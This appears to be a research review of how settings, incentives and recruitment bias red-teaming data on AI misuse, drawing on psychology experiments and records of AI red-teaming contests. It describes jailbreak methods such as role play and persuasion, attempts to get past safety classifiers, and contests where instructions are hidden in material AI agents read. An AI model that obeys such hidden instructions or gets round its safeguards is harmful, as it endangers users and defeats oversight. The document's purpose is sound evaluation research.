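The cause is hard to pin down in Milgram's experiments because he did not assign people to believe or disbelieve that the shocks were real. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) assigned what participants had at stake. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard, paid them $25 each, and gave them ordinary online banking tasks. One group of 19 played a doctor and logged in to a test account. A second group of 20 played the same doctor, but their instructions had an extra paragraph saying that he worried about his password falling into the wrong hands. The other 28 used their own accounts.

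While people worked, software on the laptop made the connection look less and less safe. It first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection. It then replaced the picture each customer had chosen as proof of the bank's identity with a misspelled notice about maintenance. Finally, it showed a full-page warning that advised against continuing. The connection was secure throughout, because the researchers had agreed to mislead people only by making them think they were less safe than they were.

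Everyone whose response the researchers could verify entered a password at the first stage, and only two people withheld one at the second, both using their own accounts. The groups differed at the warning page. There, 10 of 18 people playing the doctor entered the password, as did 12 of 17 role-players who had read about his worries, but only 8 of 22 people with their own money at risk did. Overall, 63% of role-players entered it, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts.

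Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many of the danger signs they ignored. The two role-playing groups combined differed significantly from the people using their own accounts (*p* = 0.037), which means that if role playing made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. But the cleanest comparison is between the first and third groups, because neither had read anything about security, and that difference was not significant (*p* = 0.184). The extra paragraph was meant to make people more careful, but the group that read it did slightly worse, which may well be due to chance.

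Missing data also make the size of the gap uncertain. Three people in the own-account group said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, but the researchers left them out because the software had recorded nothing. If all three had entered their passwords, the share of that group who did so would rise to 44%, and the gap would shrink from about 26 percentage points to 19. If none had, the gap would be about 31 points.

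Critics have mostly complained about the setting. Andrew Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argues that Schechter and colleagues neglected the psychology of taking part in research, which biases the results by making people look more careless than they are in ordinary life. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, point to the classroom surroundings and the sample, in which 61 of the 67 participants were students. Schechter and colleagues accept that the university setting and the fee may have made people less careful, but add that being watched may have made them more careful. They therefore can't tell whether the study overstates or understates carelessness overall.

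These criticisms matter more for the headline finding about bank security than for the comparison between groups, since both groups sat in the same building and received the same fee. But the own-account group was also in a study, so the experiment compares a more staged setting with a less staged one. It does not measure how people behave when they bank at home with nobody watching. The full effect of staging could be larger or smaller than the gap between the groups.

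The gap seems to arise because people have less to lose in a staged setting. An earlier study that Schechter and colleagues discuss gave people made-up card details and asked them to treat these as their own. Many didn't check whether a web page was secure, because the data weren't really theirs. Someone who red-teams a model through an account from the organiser is in much the same position, because their own account isn't at risk.

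A few of the people assigned to play the doctor also forgot or ignored the instructions and logged in to their own accounts. The researchers still counted them as role players. Contest participants could similarly drop their assigned role and ask about something they actually want to know, and the transcript might not show which requests those were.

### Who answers the advertisement

The experiments described so far varied the setting but used much the same kind of people. An event's publicity also affects who turns up, and the best-known evidence on this concerns the Stanford prison experiment. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life" at $15 a day. They interviewed the 75 who responded, chose the 24 who seemed most stable, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They had planned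 to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can make good people do evil things.

In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland examined whether the advertisement had attracted a particular kind of person. A manuscript version, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, gives the details. The two researchers placed advertisements in student newspapers at six universities in Kentucky and Tennessee. Half of the papers carried the Stanford wording, with the pay raised to $70 a day for inflation, and the other half carried the same text without the words "of prison life". Applicants filled in personality questionnaires, but no prison study took place. Carnahan and McFarland screened out anyone who reported mental health problems, a criminal record or repeated antisocial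 behavior, much as the Stanford team had tried to do.

The 30 men who applied for the prison study differed from the 61 who applied for the plain one on all seven traits measured. On scales from 1 to 5, the prison-study applicants averaged 3.20 for aggression and 2.57 for social dominance (wanting some groups to rank above others), compared with 2.52 and 2.04 for the other applicants. They also scored higher on authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and lower on empathy and altruism.

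Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Carnahan and McFarland used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. On ordinary two-tailed tests, the results for authoritarianism, empathy and altruism would all narrowly miss the usual threshold. Using all seven traits, they correctly identified the advertisement a man had answered in 80% of cases, but guessing the plain one for everybody would have been right in 67%. They recognised only 16 of the 30 prison applicants, and many of the others may have just wanted the money.

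The prison advertisement also drew too few replies, so the researchers had to run it again at two universities where the plain version had already appeared. This suggests that the words "of prison life" put people off. The prison group may have been more aggressive because gentler men didn't reply, rather than because the advertisement attracted aggressive men who would otherwise have stayed away. Both explanations would produce the same difference between the groups.

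Carnahan and McFarland tested whether applicants might have described themselves as tough because they thought researchers wanted tough people for a prison study. They asked other students to imagine applying for one study or the other and to answer accordingly. The two sets of answers did not differ on any trait. This is evidence against that explanation, although students who imagine applying may not try as hard as someone hoping to earn up to $980.

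The finding's implications for the Stanford experiment are less clear. Carnahan and McFarland admit that they can't say whether their applicants would have behaved cruelly, whether the men of 1971 had similar personalities, or whether the plain-study applicants would have done any better as guards. They note that the Stanford participants averaged about 4.57 on an older authoritarianism scale, compared with 3.78 for the people on whom the scale was developed and 4.73 for a group of San Quentin prisoners. But the comparison figures date from 1950, so they are only a rough guide.

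The Stanford researchers relied on random assignment to argue that the situation shaped behaviour. Guards and prisoners came from the same pool, and personality scores mostly did not predict how people behaved in either role. That is a strong argument that the role mattered among the men who took part, but it can't show how men who ignored the advertisement would have behaved. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) make a similar point in their reply to Craig Haney and Zimbardo, *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, arguing that part of a situation's effect lies in who enters it and whom the organisers let in.

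Critics also argue that the researchers more or less asked the guards to be cruel. Banuazizi and Movahedi argued this in 1975, and others have since pointed to Zimbardo's briefing of the guards. In *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Bartels, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave some participants a guard briefing with the suggestive language and others only the basic information. In two studies, those who got the suggestive briefing gave more hostile and oppressive responses. The Stanford results could therefore reflect the briefing, the volunteers, the prison roles or all of these together, and the original study can't separate them.

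Advertisements for red-teaming events probably select people too, but perhaps for different traits. Carnahan and McFarland cite earlier findings that sensation seekers volunteer more readily for studies that sound exciting. A contest with a leaderboard may well attract them, along with people who like puzzles or want a job in AI safety. The prison study suggests that a few words in an invitation can change who comes, and that randomly assigning tasks to those who arrive will not undo this. It does not imply that an invitation to "break" a model attracts people who are more likely than average to misuse one.

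### Telling participants what the researcher wants

None of these studies measured the effect of demand characteristics in a way that can be compared across many tasks. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth tried to do that in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018). Researchers usually try to hide what they hope to find, but these economists told participants outright, pushing some one way and some the other. They used the two results as limits on what people would have done with no pressure.

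Suppose the task is to divide some money with a stranger. Let *a* be the average amount that people would give if they had no idea what the researcher wanted. Nobody can observe *a* directly, because even a neutral set of instructions may give something away. But the researcher can observe *a*⁺, the average when the instructions push people to give more, and *a*⁻, the average when they push people to give less. Then

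*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺,

as long as two assumptions hold. Each message must move people in the intended direction on average, and it must be at least as strong as any hints already in the study. If people who want to spoil the experiment outnumber those who want to help, the first assumption fails. If the study already contains a cue stronger than the added message, the second fails, and *a* may lie outside the limits.

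The same reasoning gives limits for the effect of a treatment, such as showing people a photograph of the stranger. Write 1 for the people who see the photograph and 0 for those who don't. The smallest effect compatible with the limits assumes that demand had inflated giving as much as possible with the photograph and depressed it as much as possible without it. The largest assumes the reverse. So

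*a*⁻(1) − *a*⁺(0) ≤ *a*(1) − *a*(0) ≤ *a*⁺(1) − *a*⁻(0).

In an invented example, people who see no photograph give 28 cents of a dollar when pushed to give less and 33 when pushed to give more, while people who see one give 38 and 42. The photograph's true effect then lies between 5 cents (38 minus 33) and 14 cents (42 minus 28). Demand could explain some of the difference between the groups but not all of it.

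De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to eleven standard tasks with around 19,000 participants. In the weak version, the researchers told participants that they expected people shown these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. The difference in behaviour between those told "more" and those told "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is small. In the strong version, the researchers told participants that they would be doing them a favour by going higher or lower. That one sentence raised the average difference to about 0.6 standard deviations, more than four times as large, although nobody was paid to comply.

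Economists and political scientists often cite the smaller figure as reassurance. That seems fair for most experiments, because participants probably learn less about the hypothesis from a researcher who tries to conceal it than they did from the weak message. The larger figure is more relevant when the organisers have openly asked for something.

Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even smaller effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). In a survey experiment, participants read different versions of a question or story, and the researcher compares their answers. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five such designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants, and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the differences in answers between versions. Even offering some participants extra money to answer as the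 researchers expected did not consistently produce the expected result.

A meta-analysis by Nicholas Coles and colleagues of experiments that varied the hypothesis given to participants suggests a small average effect in the direction of the hypothesis. But the effects varied widely between studies, and some went the opposite way. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular setting, especially one unlike those studied.

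### Why the results differ

The strength of the cue explains much of the disagreement. Participants can read a statement about what researchers expect and carry on as before. When researchers ask for a favour, they tell participants what to do. The cue in Orne and Evans's study was stronger still, because an experimenter stood in the room, took compliance for granted and pressed anyone who hesitated. Most of their participants did things that seem far harder to agree to than giving away a few more cents.

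People also need a reason to go along with what a researcher wants. Participants in an online survey may feel little loyalty to a researcher they will never meet, and on political questions they may care more about giving their own opinion. Mummolo and Peterson's bonus gave them a reason but had no consistent effect, so a lack of motive can't be the whole explanation.

Participants' ability to help the researcher probably explains much of the rest. If the researcher asks someone to give away more money, they know how to do it. Helping is harder in a survey experiment, because the hypothesis concerns a difference between groups and each person sees only one version. Participants who wanted to help would have to work out which version they had received, guess how people with the other version were answering, and adjust their own answer accordingly, and they may get this wrong.

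The studies also measured different things. De Quidt and colleagues measured how far a message moved the average response, while Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups. If a hint made everyone in both groups answer more favourably by the same small amount, the averages would move but the difference would stay the same. Demand could therefore move the averages quite a lot even if it rarely creates false differences.

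### What carries over to red-teaming

Claims about what people want from AI usually rest on averages or shares, such as the proportion of prompts that ask about weapons. The reassuring survey result concerns differences between groups that read different versions, so it does little to defend these claims. It is more useful for experiments that randomly assign red-teamers one of two models and compare how often each model fails. Participants who didn't know which model they had would have trouble slanting that comparison, even if they guessed what the researchers hoped for.

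All the factors that made demand effects larger are also strong in red-teaming. Participants are explicitly told to get harmful output, and prize money or pay usually gives them a motive. Trying is easy, because anyone can type a question about poison, whether or not the model answers it. Small effects from subtle hints do not show that an explicit instruction with a prize has a small effect. Even in their strong message, de Quidt and colleagues asked participants only for a favour, so the effect in red-teaming could be larger than 0.6 standard deviations. That figure isn't an estimate for red-teaming either, since dividing money and attacking a chatbot are very different tasks.

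The method of setting limits has problems for the same reason. It requires the added message to be at least as strong as the cues already present, and a sentence about what the organisers expect to see is much weaker than the task itself. If an organiser added such a sentence to a contest briefing and it hardly changed what people typed, this might only mean that the briefing had already produced most of the effect.

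The experiments on apparent danger suggest the direction of the effect on red-teamers, but not its size. People do things in a study that they would refuse to do elsewhere, partly because they trust the organiser to prevent harm, and they take less care when the account at risk isn't theirs. Both findings make it likely that red-teamers ask for worse things, and ask more openly, than the same people would at home. Measuring the difference would require data on red-teamers themselves, because a student's willingness to put a hand in a dish of acid can't be converted into a percentage of chatbot prompts.

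## What red-teaming events asked for, paid for and received

Organisers of red-teaming events have published a good deal about what they asked people to do, how they paid for it and what they received. The rules vary a lot between events, and in one case they changed overnight, so the records give some idea of how much the attacks depend on the rules, although the organisers weren't trying to measure this.

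| Event | Who took part | Task | Reward | What the organisers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowd task, 2021–22 | 324 US crowdworkers | Make an AI assistant behave badly | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | 38,961 attacks |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 people | Complete as many of 21 set challenges as possible in 50 minutes | Points, and a graphics card for each of the top three | 17,469 conversations and 2,702 accepted submissions |
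| DEF CON 32, 2024 | 495 people | Show that a model's documentation is wrong | $50 or $500 a report, plus bonuses | 200 reports |
| Anthropic jailbreak challenge, February 2025 | 339 people | Get answers to weapons-related questions on eight levels | $10,000 or $20,000 for the first to pass every level | More than 300,000 chats |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | Make AI agents do 44 set things they shouldn't | $171,800 in prizes | 1.8 million attempts and about 62,000 successes |
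| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 people from 14 countries | Extract protected data from simulated apps in seven challenges | Points, and prizes for top scorers | Attempts in English and regional languages |

### Workers who picked their own topics

Anthropic's crowd task let workers choose the topic, while most later events set the harms in advance, so its records come closest to showing what people think of by themselves. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They listed a few example topics and asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material.

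Reviewers later labelled the topics of 1,000 transcripts. The five most common labels were discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; violence; non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating; and bullying. Several are close to what workers had been told to elicit. Some people want hate speech from a model so that they can post it, but a worker could ask for it just because the instruction included the words "obnoxious" and "offensive".

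Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common labels. Rosenberg's evaluation apprehension would predict this, since these are shameful things to be seen asking for. The transcripts are also consistent with a simpler explanation, the advice about upsetting material, and with the possibility that few people ever want such output.

Nobody in the dataset tried to get harmful code, even though the models had learned some Python in training. The instruction was about what the AI would say, and the workers seem to have read it literally. Ganguli and colleagues think more expert participants might have tried to get code. They chose not to mention code in the instructions because they wanted to leave workers free to be creative. Anyone who had used the 2022 data to forecast misuse would have found no interest in AI-written malware.

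The researchers automatically computed an "intent" score from each worker's written plan, but the score is an imprecise measure of goals the researchers had commissioned. They trained the scoring model on pairs of AI replies, using the workers' choices of which reply was more harmful, and they acknowledge that human-written text is outside its training data. So the score shows roughly how much a plan resembles the AI replies that workers found harmful. Two workers who wrote the same plan to ask for bomb instructions would get the same score, even if one wanted to build a bomb and the other only wanted the fee.

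Ganguli and colleagues sensibly used the score only to check whether some models looked worse because they had happened to face nastier attacks, and their main results held up. But the score is also a column in the public dataset, where somebody could easily mistake it for a measure of what people wanted.

### Paying for quantity

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $1.50 and $1.90 per conversation. Some produced conversations quickly by asking for an insulting word again and again, changing only the target and the first letter. Ganguli and colleagues blame the pay, which rewarded finished tasks and gave workers little reason to care whether an attack was useful. Some of the offensive language in the dataset therefore probably reflects the piece-rate pay more than any interest in insults.

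Seventeen workers came from another platform, Upwork, and earned $20 an hour, so they had less reason to rush. The released data include each worker's platform, so a researcher could compare the two groups. But seventeen people is a very small sample, and any difference might come from the workers themselves rather than their pay.

About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, which is around 620 each. This matters for anyone who wants to know how common a topic is, because two attacks by the same person are more alike than two attacks by different people. If *n* attacks come from workers who each wrote *m* of them, and ρ is the correlation between two attacks by one worker in whether they concern the topic, then the number of independent attacks that would be equally informative is

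*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

As an illustration, if ρ were 0.1, *n* = 31,000 and *m* = 620 would give an *n*ₑ of only about 490. More attacks from the same 50 people would hardly raise *n*ₑ.

Repetition also occurs outside low-paid crowdwork. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which 65 teams tried to make models reveal secrets. Only 30% of the first messages in their conversations were distinct, and under 5% were distinct in their first twenty characters. Trying many small variations on a prompt is a reasonable way to find out what works, and a determined criminal might do the same. But a count of prompts then measures effort, and a topic can look popular because getting a model to comply took many tries.

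Other organisers have explicitly asked for volume. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise for the US standards institute NIST in late 2024, in which the 457 people who enrolled were asked to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models.

### Twenty-one challenges at DEF CON 31

At DEF CON 31, the organisers wrote the participants' goals. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of the 21 challenges as they could, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Judges awarded points, and each of the three top scorers won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

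The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every challenge and the number of conversations about it. The most popular challenge was to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number, with 2,350 conversations, or 13% of the total. Getting the model to do arithmetic wrong came next with 1,668. Getting instructions for secretly watching someone, probably the challenge closest to what a real misuser would want, drew 1,114. The least popular challenge, with 191, was to show that a model treated similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently.

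The figures partly reflect how hard each challenge was and how easily a participant could tell that it was finished. Inventing a landmark, which CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* says the organisers rated as a beginner's challenge, drew more than twice as many conversations as finding inconsistencies between languages, which they rated as expert. The counts therefore don't show that people most want card numbers and wrong sums from AI. They would be no better as evidence of intent if the slides listed only fraud, weapons and surveillance, but readers would be more likely to mistake them for it.

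Many of the challenges weren't about misuse. Some asked participants to make a model contradict itself or invent a mountain range, which would show that the model was unreliable, but few people would try to do this for gain. The event's purpose explains this. Mislove, a White House science official at the time, wrote that the event was based on the risks in two of the administration's policy documents, including a proposed AI bill of rights.

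In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one of the organisers recalls that they also wanted challenges suitable for teenagers and avoided topics likely to distress people. None of the 21 challenges concerns self-harm or child sexual abuse material, so the event cannot show how often people seek either. The organisers needed access that the AI companies wouldn't cut off when people kept asking for forbidden things, so participants had no account of their own to lose, much like the volunteers who logged in to somebody else's bank account in Schechter and colleagues' study.

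One of the organisers' findings supports the event's realism. In the summary of their final report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they write that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt writing. People asked for a story or a role play, or spoke with authority on a subject until the model agreed with them. Since users naturally tell chatbots about their preferences and lives, the organisers think someone could accidentally steer a model into a false answer.

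Some participants also asked questions that an ordinary user might ask. CyberScoop describes Carlos Moreno, who runs an arts nonprofit in Tulsa and worries about how Oklahoma's students will learn history if teachers avoid race. He asked a model about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering answer that left out the politician's role in passing segregation laws. A student doing homework could have asked the same question and received the same answer.

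This makes the event fairly good evidence of how models fail in normal use, but makes the transcripts worse evidence of intent. If a successful attack looks like ordinary conversation, a reader or a detector trained on the transcripts has little in the text to distinguish a contestant, a novelist and somebody with a harmful plan.

The slides present initial data, and two of their figures don't match the totals. They give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384 is 42%. They also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but the totals imply nearly eight.

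### The $50 rule at DEF CON 32

Before the 2024 event, AI Village announced that it did not want a repeat of 2023, when people looked for single examples of bad behaviour. A language model's replies are partly random, so anyone can dismiss one bad reply as a fluke. AI Village instead asked for sets of examples that showed a statistical tendency. The rules changed during the event.

The target was OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter meant to stop harmful use. Participants received a model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs, and had to show that the card was wrong. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers deliberately gave little further direction, and a panel of reviewers in the room judged the reports.

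Many people submitted single jailbreaks anyway. The reviewers sent most of these back, which frustrated participants. During the first day the panel therefore set two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration that the model failed systematically. The small payments kept people participating, but they also "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. At the end of that day the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required them to meet the $500 standard by showing a more general failure.

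The flood makes sense given the hourly pay. If the panel was equally likely to accept either kind of report, a $500 report paid more per hour only if it took less than ten times as long as a $50 one. Someone who could write up a jailbreak in 15 minutes would have had to finish a systematic report in under two and a half hours.

Farley's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* is a participant's diary of the weekend. On Friday he submitted six reports, and by closing time four had earned the small payment. That evening he noted that small payments for jailbreaks had ended and that reports now needed at least 20 different prompts. He started his first large report the same night, ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and submitted it at three in the morning. It earned $500 after the reviewers had asked for more data. He received $2,350 in all, from two large payments, seven small ones and a $1,000 prize for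 his body of work.

McGregor and colleagues describe an unnamed security engineer with exactly these winnings. He is almost certainly Farley, so the two accounts should count as one case. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. But his first large report was still about a jailbreak, so the new rule changed how much evidence he collected more than what he was looking for.

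*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, is an account by the winner of the prize for best single report. The winner started by asking for instructions for a biological attack, and earned a first bounty for getting round the refusal. On the second day the contest's instructions had changed, and a conversation with an organiser made clear that the real target was the model card. The winner spent the rest of the contest asking for legal advice, including about laws that don't exist. The model gave it readily, and the panel amended the card.

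The same person switched topics from bioterrorism to food-truck regulation in about a day, and nobody would think their wishes had changed. Friday's transcript would look alarming in a study of misuse, which would probably not include Saturday's.

The episode suggests that people adapt quickly to what an organiser will pay for, but it wasn't a controlled test, because the rule changed for everyone at once and no group kept working under the old one. By Saturday people had also had a day's practice, detailed comments from reviewers and help with software for running many prompts at once, and they were newly required to write in English. Any of these could have produced bigger and more careful reports.

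The evidence for the shift is also weak, consisting mainly of the organisers' impressions and the accounts of two people who won grand prizes. Someone who went home when the $50 payments stopped would have had less reason to write about it. The reports also don't show everything that people tried. Participants may have kept finding single jailbreaks on Saturday without submitting them. A researcher could check, because the platform logged every prompt and reply. Experiments that randomly assign different instructions avoid most of these problems.

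AI Village received a great many single examples even though it had said in advance that it didn't want them, which suggests that red-teamers don't just do as they are told. Some people probably hadn't absorbed the message. Farley overslept, missed the opening, and later had to ask what a model card was. The website he used offered four categories of harm with example prompts, which may well have looked like an invitation to jailbreak. McGregor and colleagues think the focus on getting past safeguards was typical of DEF CON's audience. In Orne's terms, the announcement was only one cue among several, and habit, the website and the payments all encouraged people to submit single examples.

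### Contests that fix the harm

Recent contests leave participants much less choice of goal. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, people tried to get past new classifiers guarding its model Claude. They had to obtain answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on eight levels, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the bounty company involved. The first person to pass all eight would earn $10,000, or $20,000 for doing it with a single universal jailbreak. Four teams shared a total of $55,000, according to a later HackerOne summary.

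The 339 participants had 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each. A topic classifier run over those chats would presumably find what looked like enormous demand for weapons of mass destruction, but all of it would come from the questions Anthropic had chosen. The chats are still good evidence of how much effort Anthropic's classifiers withstood, which is what Anthropic wanted to know.

The 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute covered a wider range of behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* sorts the contest's 44 target behaviours into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with safety rules, giving out prohibited information, and taking prohibited actions. In one scenario, the contestant had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified to it as a 14-year-old.

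The prizes rewarded breadth and speed as well as skill. Gray Swan (2025) lists awards for finding many breaks, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way, and for newcomers. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews. Five people tied for first with 924 unique breaks each, and speed decided their order. The contest had 44 behaviours and 22 models, and 924 is 44 times 21, so the leaders had probably run out of combinations to break, or nearly so.

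If so, their successes are spread almost evenly over every harm on the list, because winning requires it. The successes of someone who intended misuse would look quite different, since a person who wants to steal money, for example, has no use for the 43 other kinds of failure.

Singapore's government has run two red-teaming challenges. In 2024 participants tested models for biased stereotypes, and in 2026 they tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. Under the rules in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), published by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, the points for a task depended on how many people solved it. IMDA's full report describes the participants as experts in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics. The organisers chose to switch from bias to data leakage, so the switch is not evidence of a change in what people in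 Asia want from AI.

The 2026 results also show that the effort an attack takes can depend on the app rather than on the attacker's intent. IMDA compares a participant's attempts to get data out of the same app in two languages. The English attempt took more than an hour and 58 techniques, while in Khmer one plain question was enough. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports the same general pattern, with apps far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages. The participant's goal was the same in both languages, although the English transcript might suggest determination and the Khmer one idle curiosity.

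Gray Swan has tried to make its latest contest more realistic. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the $300,000 competition opened in October and has new scenarios each week until early November. Its sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI calls the contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, and notes that the agents run in the same kind of software that customers use.

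That realism helps find flaws, because an attack that works in the contest is more likely to work outside it. But it doesn't make the contestants' reasons more like a criminal's, since Gray Swan still supplies the scenarios and prize money, and runs everything in a sealed environment so that nobody gets hurt.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Judges also influence the picture of misuse, since prizes, benchmarks and published success rates all depend on their decisions. In Anthropic's crowd task, reviewers often disagreed with one another about whether an attack had worked. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa,

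κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32 for the original worker and three reviewers together. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the worker raised it to 0.55. If raters would agree half the time by chance, 0.49 means that they agreed on about three-quarters of pairs.

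One challenge at DEF CON 31 was to make a model rank some groups of people below others. A participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions, and CyberScoop reports that the experts couldn't agree on whether this counted. AI Village had already learned from a trial run at Howard University that one grader wasn't enough, because its organiser lacked the cultural background to judge some submissions.

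McGregor and colleagues write that at DEF CON 32, whether an output was harmful sometimes depended on the asker's state of mind, and that a refusal could be wrong if the asker had a harmless purpose. The reviewers could talk to the participants, but asking about their purpose wouldn't have helped, because it was to win a bounty. The reviewers had to imagine a user and decide what that user wanted, so a record that marks such an output as harmful includes their guess about the imagined user's intent.

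### Who keeps taking part

A few people do much of the work in contests too. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 of the almost 2,000 people in its 2025 challenge, and the top ten took about 31% of the money. Under the rules for a smaller contest, *DEF CON 33*, Gray Swan pays people only once their winnings exceed $100 and carries smaller sums over to future contests, which gives occasional winners a reason to come back. Regular contestants learn what the judges accept, and their habits appear across successive datasets.

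The skills needed have also changed. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models. Attacking an agent now takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep its community of about 15,000 from shrinking.

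Changes in who enters contests make it harder to use them to track misuse over time. If attacks in the 2026 data look more technical than those from 2024, the reason could be that criminals have become more sophisticated, or that lawyers stopped entering while programmers stayed.

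## Experiments that vary red-teaming instructions

Unlike the rule change at DEF CON 32, a 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues was a controlled test. They gave different instructions to otherwise identical red-teamers, which were AI agents rather than people. They based the experiment on their review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, most of them automated.

### Thirteen ways instructions differ

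The review found thirteen respects in which instructions vary. The experiment could only manipulate or record some of them.

| What varies | Range in practice | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one area such as medicine | Assigned |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Recorded afterwards |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete sample attacks | Recorded afterwards |
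| Definitions of harm | None, a brief gloss, or criteria for many categories | Recorded afterwards |
| Expertise | Members of the public to licensed professionals | Fixed |
| Target | Chat windows to agents with access to other systems | Five models, same kind of access |
| Rules of conduct | Lists of forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethics | Came with the source text |
| Role | Prompting only, or also judging and reporting | Fixed |
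| Evaluation | A yes-or-no mark afterwards, or a score during the attack | Fixed |
| Form of the findings | Free-form, or a required template | Fixed |
| Time and resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a cap on queries | Fixed |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each person separately | Fixed |
| Reward | Pay, prizes, or appeals to help AI safety | Not applicable |

Two exercises that look for the same kind of harm in the same system can give red-teamers almost entirely different instructions. Instructions also tend to restrict people but lift restrictions on AI agents. Organisers often set limits for people, such as a ban on deleting data. Researchers who use AI agents often tell the agents that no law or ethical standard binds them, because an agent trained to be safe might otherwise refuse the job.

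The review could cover only published instructions, and many reports that mention red-teaming don't include any. It also leaves out most of what organisers said in person, such as the conversation that helped redirect one prize-winner at DEF CON 32.

### Forty-five instructions for one attacker

Feffer and colleagues started with five sets of instructions that organisers had given to human red-teamers. These came from Anthropic's crowd task, a Meta project on offensive chatbots, a study of Korean stereotypes at the university KAIST, a Gray Swan exercise for security professionals, and the 2025 agent contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm, or harm to autonomy, which means restricting people's ability to make their own decisions or control their own identity and work.

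The instructions described each kind of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin. Combining the five texts, three harms and three levels of detail gave 45 sets of instructions.

The same small model that had rewritten the texts then acted as the red-teamer. It wrote 100 attack prompts for each set of instructions, and an automated procedure called PAIR refined each prompt based on the target model's replies. Across five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable result. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

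| Kind of harm | Least detail | Middle level | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All three | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

Overall, the success rate fell at the middle level of detail and then partly recovered, entirely because of attacks involving psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail helps the attacker focus, but lowers the success rate when the instructions name a harm that the target has strong safeguards against. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, the success rate for physical harm fell from 0.139 to 0.051 when the instructions named loss of life.

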